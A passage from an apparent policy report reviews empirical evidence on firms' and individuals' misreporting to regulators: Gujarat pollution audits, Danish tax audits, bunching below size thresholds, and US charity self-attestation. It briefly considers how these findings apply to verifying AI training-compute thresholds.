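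Only two of the many explanations that Abeler and colleagues considered fitted all these results, and both combine a wish to be honest with a wish to be seen as honest. This is worrying for rules with thresholds, because a firm with 52 workers can plausibly claim to have 49. It also suggests that a regulator could improve reports by being able to see the truth, even if it fines no one.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

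Reports from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat were much less honest. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to send a yearly environmental audit to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. A private audit firm visits the plant in three seasons, measures its air and water pollution and writes the report. Under the original system, the plant chose and paid the audit firm. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator for two years to test an alternative, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

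The original rules were strict on paper. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could not stay with the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for filing inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. In interviews, auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. At such prices, many auditors probably did not take all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

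The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, so the plant no longer paid them.
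- Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the engineers would check.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The engineers measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, usually about ten days after the auditor. Towards the end of the second year, they also visited a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors had not been told that this might happen. The researchers could then compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

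Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the small particles and droplets in boiler smoke. The engineers found that 59% did. Auditors reported that 73% of plants were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but the engineers found only 19% in that range.

The engineers did not find the cluster of readings just below the limit that the auditors had reported. They would have found it if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or if officials had set the limit at a level most plants already met. The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Some auditors seem to have invented numbers that made their clients look dirtier than they were, probably because writing down a figure just below the limit was cheaper than measuring and documenting a low one.

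Across all the pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, as auditors under the new system reported 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' measurements.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the improvement. The experiment cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. But reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect.

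About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less on average than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping their readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

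The regulator's penalties probably explain why. When its inspectors found a plant slightly over a limit, the regulator responded with a closure warning or an order to cut off the plant's electricity less than 10% of the time. For plants at more than ten times the limit, the figure was over 70%. An accurate report therefore put the dirtiest plants at far greater risk of these penalties than plants just over the limit. It mattered that the regulator already used such penalties. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants had lost their water or power at least once.

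The reform did not reduce non-filing, as plants under the new system were about as likely to file an audit report as the rest. Around 30% of the plants filed no report in a given year, although the law allowed the regulator to close them for it. Those that did not file usually said that the audit rule did not apply to them. Duflo and colleagues also found signs that the non-filers under the old system included especially dirty plants.

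Duflo and colleagues estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. Duflo and colleagues report in a research summary that the Gujarat government adopted the reforms in January 2015.

### Second reports on Danish incomes

Tax authorities in rich countries audit few people and impose fairly modest penalties, yet most people pay what they owe. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, tested whether people comply because cheating would be detected, rather than because of the guilt, patriotism or social norms that many researchers have credited. Employers, banks and pension funds report most people's income directly to the tax authority, which compares their figures with the tax return. An employee who understates a salary will therefore almost certainly be caught,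 even if the authority audits hardly anyone.

Kleven and colleagues worked with the Danish tax authority to draw a representative sample of about 42,800 taxpayers. Without warning, inspectors thoroughly audited the returns that a random half of them filed in 2007. Evasion came to about 37% of the income that only the taxpayer reports, but 0.3% of the income that someone else reports too. Because employers and other institutions reported about 95% of all income, total evasion was only about 1.8%. These are minimum figures, since an auditor can't find income that leaves no trace.

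Kleven and colleagues conclude that Danes pay their taxes mainly because they cannot cheat, and less because they are willing to pay. The experiment randomised audits but not types of income, and people who run their own businesses may differ from employees. Their income is also harder to calculate, so some of the 37% may be honest mistakes. But age, sex, marital status, church membership and place of residence, which might stand in for social attitudes, explained little of the evasion compared with whether a person had self-reported income.

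The second year of the experiment gives stronger evidence that detection matters. The tax authority wrote to randomly chosen employees, telling some that they would certainly be audited and others that half of their group would be. Employees who received a letter were more likely than those who did not to correct their pre-filled returns upwards, and the effect was larger when the audit was certain. Taxpayers audited the year before also reported more income, and almost all of the increase was in self-reported income.

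Whether these effects are large depends on the comparison. Kleven and colleagues call the effect of a past audit strong, while Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, calls it very modest because it was only about 1% of income. But most income figures were already accurate because someone other than the taxpayer had reported them. A 1% increase in total reported income is large if nearly all of it has to come from the 5% of income that only taxpayers report.

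### Inspections in Norway

In Telle's study, the Norwegian environmental agency, as part of its routine work, randomly assigned firms either to audit themselves or to be inspected. The firms did not know that they were part of an experiment. Inspectors found more violations than the self-auditing firms reported, and the random assignment rules out the explanation that inspectors went to worse firms. Telle interprets the gap as evasion, though an inspector may also notice violations that an owner honestly misses.

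The agency also told some firms that it would inspect more often. This announcement had no effect on compliance, while an actual inspection substantially improved a firm's later compliance. Telle attributes the announcement's failure to the agency's frequent use of warnings. If the first violation an inspector finds leads only to a warning, doubling inspections just doubles the chance of a warning. The agency raised p in the expected penalty pF, but F stayed close to zero.

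An inspected firm, by contrast, may expect the agency to return and punish a second violation, much as in Harrington's model, where firms with a record of violations face closer inspection. Inspectors also explain the rules and suggest technical solutions, so a firm may comply afterwards because it has learned how. If firms mainly need information, a regulator could send advisers, but if they respond to the threat of a second visit, advice alone will have little effect.

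*A dissolving paradox* (Nyborg and Telle, 2004), an earlier study of Norwegian enforcement data, also casts doubt on the idea that firms comply without pressure. The agency inspected firms less than once a year and seldom fined violators, yet serious violations seemed fairly rare. Nyborg and Telle found that minor violations, for which enforcement was lax, were common. Firms faced a credible threat of punishment for serious violations, which were less common. The data are observational, so other differences between minor and serious violations may explain part of the gap, including how easily a firm can commit a minor one by accident.

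The Danish letters changed what people reported, but the Norwegian announcement had no effect on firms' behaviour. Each Danish recipient was told that they personally faced a 50% or 100% chance of an audit, and inspectors corrected and penalised what they found. The Norwegian firms heard about a general increase in inspections by an agency known for issuing warnings.

The size of the incentive also matters in laboratory audit experiments. Kleven and colleagues describe experiments in which subjects, mostly students, earn income, report it and face random audits. Higher penalties and more frequent audits consistently raise compliance, but the effect is quite small at realistic levels. Subjects also evade more than real taxpayers seem to, perhaps because no such experiment that Kleven and colleagues knew of included an employer or bank reporting the same income.

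### Appeals to honesty

The field evidence that appeals to conscience improve reporting is poor, though they might work if people dislike lying and would cost a regulator far less than inspections. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod tested such appeals on taxpayers in a randomised experiment published in 2001. Kleven and colleagues report that the experiment's appeals to social norms and fairness had no effect on compliance.

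Threats do not work reliably either. In an experiment with about 1,700 Minnesota taxpayers, the same three researchers sent letters threatening an audit. The effects differed by income and by how easily people could evade tax. Among people with the highest incomes, those who received the threat reported less than those who did not, although Kleven and colleagues note that the difference was not statistically significant.

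The best-known experiment in favour of honesty appeals rested partly on fabricated data. In 2012, Shu and colleagues reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top instead of the bottom. Their evidence included laboratory experiments and mileage figures that customers had given to a car insurer. The idea attracted governments and companies because moving a signature line costs almost nothing. In 2020, the original researchers and others reported that they had failed to replicate the laboratory result. In 2021, outside researchers showed that the insurance data were fabricated, and the journal retracted the paper.

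A regulator that wants to replace inspections with appeals has little evidence to support it, although neither the retraction nor a single failed experiment on taxpayers proves that every appeal is useless. Abeler and colleagues are more hopeful about rules that rely on voluntary honesty, particularly when lying is likely to damage a person's reputation. A reminder is not enough to create that risk, but a labour ministry could, for instance, publish each firm's reported headcount so that employees could compare it with the number of people they see at work. The die-roll experiments make this seem worth trying, but they did not test it on firms.

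### Why laboratory honesty and false plant reports can both be true

Most subjects in the die-roll studies gave up money to stay honest or nearly honest, while auditors in Gujarat routinely invented readings. One obvious difference is the stakes. The die-roll studies offered at most $50 for a lie, while a plant in Gujarat could lose its electricity. Within the range tested in experiments, the stakes hardly mattered. An extra dollar changed the average score by −0.005 in comparisons between studies and by +0.003 within them.

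Abeler and colleagues infer that higher stakes would be unlikely to make everyone lie as much as possible, but this extrapolates far beyond the data. Taken literally, a slope of +0.003 would bring the score to its maximum at around $250, while a slope of −0.005 would mean that people become more honest as the stakes rise. Neither is a sensible forecast for an exemption worth $20 million, which is 400,000 times the largest amount in the studies.

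Abeler and colleagues left out studies in which people could decide whether to take part after learning the rules, so their average describes people who had not sought out the task. Plants under the old Gujarat system, however, could look for an auditor that would give them a good report. Even if most auditors had wanted to be honest, a few lenient ones could have taken much of the business, and the others would have had to match them or lose clients. This competition probably matters more than differences in character, since the same audit firms reported more truthfully once plants could no longer choose or pay them.

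Repeated dealings can encourage honesty or discourage it. Subjects who reported many die rolls or coin flips to the same experimenter did not become less honest. In Gujarat, an auditor that expected to work for the same plant next year had a reason to please it, and a reputation for leniency could attract other clients. In Norway, a firm that expected the inspector to return had a reason to comply. The effect seems to vary with whether the reporter's future income depends on the party that wants the truth or the party that wants to hide it.

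Auditors in Gujarat may also have had little reputation to lose by filing another false report, because the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed before the experiment that the audits were unreliable. And a reading just below the limit attracts less attention than a very low one, which fits the laboratory finding that people lie more when the lie is plausible.

An organisation also spreads the guilt. In a die-roll study, one person sees the number, lies about it and keeps the money. In Gujarat, the plant's owner gained from the false report, but the auditor wrote it. The owner could leave the details to the auditor, who could think of the number as something the owner had ordered. Large companies divide the work further, among the engineers who record a figure, the lawyers who decide what counts and the executive who signs. None of the experiments measured how guilt changes when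 people share it. Some evidence suggests that it matters little who loses the money. In most die-roll studies the experimenter bears the loss, but in almost a dozen another subject does, and people behaved much the same.

### How far the results apply to large firms

None of these experiments involved a large corporation deciding whether to report that it fell under a costly rule. The Danish study covered individuals. The Gujarat plants had all reported capital investment of less than 100 million rupees, or about $2 million. Telle describes the Norwegian experiment as small.

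The die-roll results are the least likely to carry over to companies. They show that many people are reluctant to lie when the gain is personal and small. A chief executive may feel the same reluctance as a student in a laboratory, but also has a duty to shareholders, legal advice on how the rule could be read, and staff who can prepare the figure. Size may also encourage honesty, because a false headcount at a company with thousands of employees requires more people to keep quiet than one at a workshop, and any of them might tell the regulator. The experiments do not show which effect is larger.

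The Danish result should apply to large firms wherever someone outside the firm also knows the fact being reported and has no interest in hiding it. Employers and banks gain little from understating the incomes of their employees and customers. Auditors in Gujarat were also outsiders, but the plants they audited paid their fees, and their reports were badly wrong. A second report is therefore most useful when its author does not depend on the first reporter for business.

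The Gujarat result probably has the widest relevance, because the arrangement it tested is so common. In every third-party audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hires the auditor directly. They caution that their results come from one reform in one sector and cover only two years, and that the engineers might eventually start colluding with the auditors. Larger firms would need a different design. A financial auditor may take a long time to learn a company's books, so they suggest assignments that last several years. If only a few audit firms serve a market, each has a more valuable reputation to protect, but Duflo and colleagues point to recent US experience as a sign that even very concentrated markets need oversight to keep reports reliable.

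A regulator copying the reform would also need something it could measure again. Engineers in Gujarat could return to the same chimney or outlet about ten days later and take another sample. A checker would have to rely on records to verify a headcount on a past date or the computation used to build a finished AI model, and the firm being checked may have kept most of those records itself.

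## Statistical traces of misreporting just below thresholds

Few regulators will assign inspections at random, but the reports they already hold can contain evidence of misreporting. If a duty begins at €10 million of revenue and firms want to avoid it, more firms than expected will report €9.9 million and fewer will report €10.1 million. Economists call the excess just below the threshold "bunching". It shows that firms respond to the threshold, but not whether they hid sales or turned customers away.

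### Measuring the excess

An analyst sorts the reports into narrow revenue bands and counts the firms in each. Small firms outnumber large ones, so the count normally falls smoothly as revenue rises. The analyst then fits a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands close to the threshold, and uses the curve to estimate how many firms those bands would have held without the threshold.

Suppose the bands are €100,000 wide and the curve predicts about 400 firms in each band near the €10 million threshold. If 520 firms report revenue in the last band below the threshold, the excess is 120. If the first two bands above it contain 320 and 360 firms, 120 are missing there. Analysts often require the excess to equal the number missing, and widen the range they exclude when fitting the curve until the two numbers match. This assumes that no firm closed because of the threshold.

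The excess can also be put in euros:

120 ÷ 400 × €100,000 = €30,000.

In other words, the excess is as large as if every firm within €30,000 above the threshold had moved just below it.

The method shows how many extra firms are in the band, but not which ones they are. About 400 of the 520 firms would have been there anyway, so an inspector who picked one at random would have a 23% chance of finding a firm that had moved into the band. Even that firm might have made a real adjustment and filed a true report, so a researcher needs a second set of figures to tell whether it misreported.

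### Hidden revenue in Spain

In 1995, Spain's tax authority set up a unit to monitor firms with more than €6 million in annual revenue. Firms on both sides of that threshold face the same main taxes and paperwork, but the unit has more auditors per firm, and they are better qualified. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, studied 285,570 firms that reported between €3 million and €9 million from 1995 to 2007. They found an excess of firms just below €6 million, equivalent to an average reduction in reported revenue of €94,000. Many firms did not reduce their reported revenue, and the estimated average reduction among those that did was between €276,000 and €520,000.

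They then looked at what firms spent on materials and wages for each euro of revenue. If a firm had held back production to stay under €6 million, it would probably be more productive than a typical firm of that size and spend less on both per euro. Both ratios would be low just below the threshold and jump up above it. If a firm had merely underreported its revenue, its spending on materials and wages would be high relative to its reported revenue, so both ratios would drop above the threshold.

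Materials fell from almost 80% of revenue to 78% at the threshold, while wages rose from about 10% to 11%. This pattern is consistent with firms hiding revenue, overstating materials and understating wages, each of which saves some tax. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez conclude that real cuts in production cannot fully explain it. Some firms may still have cut production, and the ratios come from the firms' own accounts.

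Reported taxable profit also rose at the threshold, from 5% of revenue to 6%. The gap persisted far from €6 million, where firms had no reason to bunch. Firms well below the threshold therefore seem to have misreported too, and counting the excess firms just below €6 million would miss them. Bunching measures only how much reports change because of the threshold, so total misreporting could be much larger.

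The firms that stayed just above €6 million offer a rough measure of the lying cost. An estimated two-thirds of the firms expected there did not move below the threshold. On average, they reported about €60,000 more taxable profit than they would have under lighter monitoring, and so paid about €19,500 in tax that they could have avoided by reporting slightly less revenue. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez infer that hiding revenue would have cost these firms at least that much, or 5.9% of their taxable profit. This assumes that every firm that stayed had weighed the choice, but some managers may not have known about the threshold or have misjudged what the year's revenue would be.

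### Payroll records in France

French payroll records give a more direct test because they contain the headcount that each firm was supposed to report. The spike at 49 does not appear in these records. Askenazy and colleagues also compared the two sources firm by firm, using the same definition of headcount for both.

The declared and recalculated headcounts often differed even where nothing was at stake. Only 10% to 20% of firms declared exactly the recalculated number, and about half of those below 50 employees declared too few. At 50 employees, the share declaring too few rose to about 70%. Ordinary mistakes and imperfect records would affect firms of 49 and 50 about equally, so the jump of roughly 20 percentage points is better evidence of deliberate misreporting than the 70% share.

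The size of the understatements also suggests that they were deliberate. The share of firms leaving out exactly one employee jumped among firms with 50 employees, the share leaving out two jumped among firms with 51, and so on, so that the declared figure was 49 in each case. Askenazy and colleagues still detected this pattern among firms with more than 70 employees. They found no similar pattern among firms that overstated their headcount.

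Misreporting seems to have exempted these firms from labour-law duties in practice, although the figure on the tax return had no legal bearing on those duties. The share of firms with a works council rose from around 25% to 60% once the declared headcount passed 49. It hardly changed when the recalculated full-time-equivalent workforce, a measure much closer to the legal test, passed 50. Profit-sharing payments followed the same pattern.

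Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, explain why the tax headcount mattered even though it was not the legal one. Calculating the legal headcount required details of every employment contract, which neither individual workers nor outside unions could get, and employers did not have to declare the result. The tax headcount was usually the only public figure. A union looking for firms that should have a works council would have used it, and so would have missed a firm that declared 49.

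Askenazy and colleagues found that firms that understated their size later grew about as fast as similar firms that declared 50 or more employees. One would expect slower growth if the understating firms had really been limiting their growth to stay below the threshold. The comparison is observational, and these firms had already performed worse economically for years beforehand. Still, the finding counts against the view that the spike at 49 consists mainly of firms that stopped hiring.

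### Slower reported growth in India

A firm that reports revenue just below a threshold every year may look suspicious. Until 2017, Indian manufacturers had to register for a central excise tax, a form of value-added tax, once their annual revenue reached 15 million rupees (about $180,000). Tax officials chose which firms to audit partly by looking for growth that departed from a firm's past trend, and firms could find this out. A manufacturer that grew quickly to 14.9 million rupees and then stopped would have risked an audit.

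Choudhary and Gupta (2024), in *Dynamics of Firm Growth around Tax Thresholds*, found that manufacturers slowed their reported growth well before they reached a tax threshold. They used corporate tax returns from 2009 to 2016, with service firms, which were not subject to the tax, as a comparison group. The slowdown began at about 9 million rupees in revenue, while a conventional analysis would have found bunching only from about 13 million. Between 9 million and 15 million rupees, reported revenue growth was 13.7 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. Manufacturers outside this range grew by 33.3% a year on average.

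Growth in their reported spending on raw materials, fuel and wages did not change significantly, although a manufacturer that was really producing less should have needed less of all three. Choudhary and Gupta therefore attribute the slowdown to hidden revenue. As in Spain, the comparison figures came from the firms themselves, so this is weaker evidence than payroll records. A manufacturer that cut production and also exaggerated its costs could have shown the same pattern.

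Using the exempt service firms as a comparison also avoided the need to fit a curve across the threshold. Several economists have questioned the assumptions behind such curves, because the analyst cannot use the data closest to the threshold. The comparison with service firms assumes that, without the tax, the difference in growth between the two groups would have been about the same at every level of revenue. The difference did stay roughly constant below 9 million rupees and above the threshold.

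### Avoiding disclosure in Europe

Private firms in Europe must publish more of their accounts once they pass certain size thresholds. *Size management by European private firms to minimize proprietary costs of disclosure* (Bernard, Burgstahler and Kaya, 2018) estimates that at least 8% of firms near the thresholds for publishing an income statement keep their size down to stay below them, and that the average firm that does so gives up more than 6% of its assets. Firms with more to lose from showing their figures to competitors and customers were more likely to do it.

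A drop in total assets does not always reflect real adjustment, because a firm can easily lower them for a day. A firm with €300,000 in the bank and a €300,000 loan can repay the loan on 30 December and borrow again in January. Its balance sheet for 31 December then shows €300,000 less in assets, though its business has hardly changed. An auditor would find nothing false in the accounts. A threshold based on average assets over the year would make this harder.

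### What makes bunching larger or smaller

Bunching depends first on what firms want to avoid, which in these cases seems to have been scrutiny more than higher tax rates. For part of the Spanish study period, small firms paid a corporate tax rate 5 percentage points lower than larger ones. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found no bunching at the revenue limit for this tax break, although the limit moved several times. A firm that escapes the large-taxpayer unit can go on understating its profits and wages as well as its revenue, which may be worth more than a lower rate on its declared profit. A firm that falsely reports revenue below €6 million is also less likely to have that figure checked.

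Even a modest duty can lead to bunching. In Delhi, a firm's self-reported turnover decided how often it had to file value-added tax returns. Luksic and Mittal (2019), in *Red Tape*, found bunching below every threshold, and a later change in the filing rules allowed them to confirm that the thresholds had caused it. Underreporting accounted for part of the bunching.

However, firms do not always want the exemption. Buyers within a value-added tax system can reclaim the tax on purchases from registered suppliers, so a small supplier may lose customers if it does not register. In *Propagating Formality via Value Added Tax Networks*, Rios and Seetharam (2017) found that small firms in the Indian state of Karnataka were willing to pay 1% to 4% more tax to join the system. A missing spike just below a registration threshold may therefore mean only that the exemption was worth little to firms.

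The shape of the spike depends partly on how easily firms can manipulate the figure they report. A French employer could write 49 employees on the tax return as easily as 52, and the excess was concentrated at 48 and 49. The Spanish excess was more spread out. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez suggest that a firm may have to hide a large sale completely or not at all, which can leave its reported revenue well below the threshold. Some firms may also split into several legal entities, each with revenue below €6 million.

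Bunching can be larger when other parties hold records of a firm's sales. In the Spanish data, manufacturers and other firms that sold mostly to businesses bunched about twice as much as retailers, restaurants and hotels. Their responses were equivalent to €110,000 to €150,000 of revenue, compared with €60,000 to €70,000. Business customers record their purchases to claim tax credits, so a determined auditor can check the seller's books against theirs, but a diner who pays cash leaves no such record. The extra auditors above €6 million were therefore a greater threat to a metalworks than to a restaurant, which gave the metalworks more reason to stay below the threshold.

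This is consistent with the Danish results, because the Danish authority compared employers' and banks' figures with everyone's tax returns. Spain's computers also cross-checked every return, but staff had to follow up the discrepancies, and fewer staff did so below €6 million. Restaurants may well have hidden more revenue than manufacturers and bunched less simply because they could hide it on both sides of the threshold.

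Better records can also shift misreporting from revenue to costs. Agarwal, Alok and colleagues (2023) found in *Impact of Third-party Reporting on Corporate Tax Evasion* that after India's nationwide Goods and Services Tax extended third-party reporting, firms understated their revenue less but exaggerated costs that nobody else could verify. The spike below a revenue threshold could shrink after such a reform while firms still paid too little tax.

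### Sloped duties and several criteria

In the example of Alder, the furniture maker, duties cost firms with 50 or more workers €30,000 a year, hiding workers cost €500 times the square of the number hidden, and every firm with 50 to 56 workers reported 49. With 100 firms of each size, 800 would report 49 workers and none would report 50 to 56. A legislature can reduce the incentive to misreport by phasing duties in.

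If the law instead charged €1,000 for each worker above 49, hiding one worker would save €1,000 and cost €500, but hiding a second would save another €1,000 and cost another €1,500. Every firm above the threshold would therefore hide exactly one worker. The spike at 49 would shrink from 800 firms to 200, with no gap above it. More firms would misreport, since even a firm of 300 would leave one worker out, but each would be off by only one. A levy or a profit-sharing formula can increase with each worker in this way, but a duty to set up a works council can't.

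Economists call a sudden jump in the total burden a notch, and they call a change in the rate at which the burden grows a kink. The Indian excise tax had both. Firms that had used the full exemption paid tax only on revenue above 15 million rupees, which created a kink. At 40 million rupees, firms lost the exemption and owed tax from the first rupee, which created a notch. With a hypothetical tax rate of 10%, and ignoring credits for inputs, going 100,000 rupees over the first threshold would cost a firm 10,000 rupees in tax, while going over the second would cost at least 1.5 million.

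Yet Choudhary and Gupta found no slowdown below 40 million rupees. At 15 million, many firms also began to file monthly returns and face audits based on them, and this change, unlike the tax, came all at once. By 40 million rupees, they had been filing for some time, so a false figure was probably harder to sustain. Phasing in a tax does little to discourage misreporting if scrutiny still begins at a single threshold.

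Using several criteria can make a threshold harder to avoid, depending on how the law combines them. German limited-liability companies count as small if they fall below at least two of three limits: about €5 million in assets, about €10 million in sales, and 50 employees. A company with €5.2 million in assets, €9 million in sales and 52 employees can become small by lowering either its assets or its headcount, and will presumably choose whichever is easier. If exceeding any one limit were enough to lose the exemption, the company would have to lower both. A law for AI developers that used both training compute and training cost would also have to specify whether a developer loses the exemption by exceeding one limit or only by exceeding both.

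Multiple criteria also make misreporting harder to detect statistically. The excess of firms just below the limits is spread over several distributions, and many firms near one limit have no reason to get below it because the other criteria already settle their category. Spain had a second, smaller spike at about €4.75 million in revenue, linked to a rule on external audits that also depended on other measures. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found this spike harder to interpret. A small spike under such a rule does not show that few firms misreported.

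Some rules apply only after a firm has exceeded the threshold for several years. Under a 2019 French law, certain duties, including profit-sharing, apply only after five consecutive years above it. A firm that briefly hires extra staff no longer needs to hide them. But a firm that has permanently grown could now restart the five-year count by reporting 49 employees once, which makes a single false report more valuable to it.

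### Why the method tells little about AI training runs

Spotting bunching requires a large population. If 400 firms are expected in a band, chance would typically move the count by about 20, so an excess of 120 is very unlikely to be an accident. But if an analyst expected four training runs just below 10^26 FLOP and found five, chance would produce a count at least that high about 37% of the time, assuming the runs were independent. That probability would fall below 1% only if the analyst found at least ten runs, six more than expected, so more than half of the runs in the band would have to be there because of the threshold.

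The expected figure of four would be little more than a guess, because few developers can afford runs of this size and there are too few runs to fit a smooth curve. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez could pool 13 years of Spanish data, and the bunching was similar in every year. Pooling several years of AI models would mix periods in which the largest training runs differed greatly in size. Developers also choose compute budgets in large steps, according to how many chips they have and for how long, so several runs might end up close together for that reason alone.

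Many developers do not disclose their training compute. Outsiders can estimate it, but if their estimate could be off by 30%, they cannot tell whether a run used 9×10^25 FLOP or 1.1×10^26. The developers that publish a figure may be those with the least to hide. Developers that file nothing would not appear in the distribution.

A published figure of 9×10^25 FLOP is therefore weak evidence of misreporting, and the lack of a visible cluster is weak evidence of honesty. The French comparison would work better with so few cases, because an analyst can check one firm's declared headcount against its payroll records without fitting a curve. Doing the same for a training run would require a second record of the computation.

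## Self-certified exemptions checked against other records

The fullest comparison of self-reports with a second record concerns small American charities. Since July 2014, they have been able to get tax exemption by ticking boxes on an online form, and anyone can check the answers of thousands of them against public documents.

### Charity status by attestation

A US charity generally pays no income tax, and donors can deduct their gifts to it. To get this status, most organisations apply to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. The long application, Form 1023, takes more than nine hours to prepare. The short one, Form 1023-EZ, was three pages when the IRS introduced it. Applicants using the short form attest under penalty of perjury that they meet the legal requirements, but send no documents to prove it.

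The applicant also ticks a box to certify that it has worked through a checklist of conditions and may use the short form. Its assets must be no more than $250,000, and its yearly receipts must not have exceeded $50,000 in any of the past three years or be expected to in the next three. Churches, schools and some other kinds of organisation must use the long form whatever their size.

The same law decides who is a charity whether or not an organisation uses the short form. Under the operational test, an organisation must mainly do charitable, educational or similar work, and must not serve private interests. Under the organisational test, its founding document must have a purpose clause that limits it to exempt purposes and a dissolution clause that ensures any assets left when it closes go to such purposes. In nine states, state law makes up for a missing dissolution clause.

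### Reading 408 founding documents

The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an office within the IRS that represents taxpayers' interests, had proposed a shorter form in 2011, but objected that the IRS's short form asked for too little information. For its *2015 Annual Report to Congress*, the staff compared applicants' attestations with their founding documents. By late March 2015, the IRS had approved about 26,000 corporations on the short form. About 11,000 of them were in 20 states that published founding documents online for free. The staff drew a random sample of 420 and found legible documents for 408.

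Of the 408 organisations, 149 (37%) failed the organisational test. Seventy had neither an adequate purpose clause nor an adequate dissolution clause, 54 lacked only an adequate purpose clause, and 25 lacked only an adequate dissolution clause. The margin of error is five percentage points, and the result applies to corporations in those 20 states. Eighteen organisations were also of a type that may not use the short form, such as schools and churches.

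Finding and reading a document took 2.7 minutes on average. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Form 1023-EZ* estimated that handling a bad one, including requesting an amendment, takes about an hour. If 37% of all 26,000 corporations had needed an hour and the rest three minutes, the IRS would have spent roughly 10,000 hours, the work of about seven full-time staff over the nine months in question. It would also have had to request documents from applicants in states that did not publish them.

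The Taxpayer Advocate Service repeated the study in the same states and found failure rates of 26% in 2016, 42% in 2017 and 46% (159 of 347 organisations) in 2019 (*Study of the Extent to Which the IRS Continues to Erroneously Approve*). The rate did not fall after the IRS began asking applicants in 2018 to describe their mission or main activities in up to 250 characters. The rise from 42% to 46% could easily be chance in samples of a few hundred, but the difference between 37% and 46% is less likely to be.

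### When the IRS asked for evidence

The IRS also checks a random 3% of short-form applications more closely before deciding on them. Its specialists ask for the founding document, a description of activities, and figures for revenue and expenses. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The IRS Approves Many Applications for Tax-Exempt Status Almost Automatically*, they approved 301 of the 411 applications they finished reviewing in the first six months, or 73%. Later in 2015 the approval rate was 77%, compared with 95% for all short-form applications.

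Much of the 18-point gap does not come from false claims. The IRS's *Form 1023-EZ Update Report*, which covers the first two years, lists 2,283 completed reviews and only one denial, which is a finding that the organisation failed a legal test. Nearly all the other failures were rejections, after which an applicant may try again. Of 421 rejections that the IRS analysed, 42% went to applicants that were not entitled to use the short form, and about 35% to applicants that never answered the IRS's letter. Some of those that didn't answer may have given up on a false claim, while others may have missed the letter because a volunteer treasurer had moved. More applicants answered after the IRS began telephoning those that had not replied.

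The Taxpayer Advocate Service nevertheless concluded from the same reviews that almost 20% of applicants did not legally qualify. One reason for the difference may be that the IRS let applicants correct their documents. It told them what was wrong and approved those that attested to having fixed it, without asking to see the amendment, even though the reviews began because attestations might be unreliable.

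The IRS also reports that 89% of rejected applicants that reapplied on a different form won approval. This is weak evidence that the others deserved approval too, because the figure covers only about 410 organisations that chose to reapply and had received a decision, while the IRS had rejected 4,152 short-form applications in all.

Over three-quarters of the applicants rejected in these reviews as ineligible for the short form said in their replies that they had, or expected, receipts above the $50,000 limit. That is at least 130 organisations, or about 6% of all completed reviews. Each had ticked a box saying it was eligible, then gave the disqualifying figure when an official asked. An applicant that had lied about the limit would have had good reason to lie again, so many of them had probably skipped or misread the checklist. Some may have knowingly ticked the box but been unwilling to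 write down a false number.

### Mistakes and fraud

The founding documents contain similar signs of error. Some named a charity to receive the assets on closure but did not say what would happen if that charity no longer existed. Others described a worthy mission without limiting the organisation to it. An honest founder gains nothing from either omission and could fix it with a short amendment. Alexander Reid, a lawyer, says in *Many Groups Granted Tax-Exempt Status Don't Qualify* (Stokeld 2020) that most people cannot meet the technical requirements without specialised legal help. In the French headcount data, understatements jumped exactly where understating became advantageous, but nobody has found a comparable pattern in the missing clauses.

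One approved organisation had no purpose clause, and its dissolution clause, quoted by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, left all its assets to the person who had registered it. Eight organisations in the 2015 sample had filed income tax returns as ordinary corporations, so they may still have been businesses.

Adequate paperwork did not guarantee that an organisation was a genuine charity either. A memorial fund for a dead comedian had adequate clauses, but its website said donations would help pay for his two children's education. Another organisation with adequate clauses was a for-profit business, according to its website. The document check therefore flags many organisations that may be harmless and passes some that are not. The 37% measures legal non-compliance and cannot serve as an estimate of fraud.

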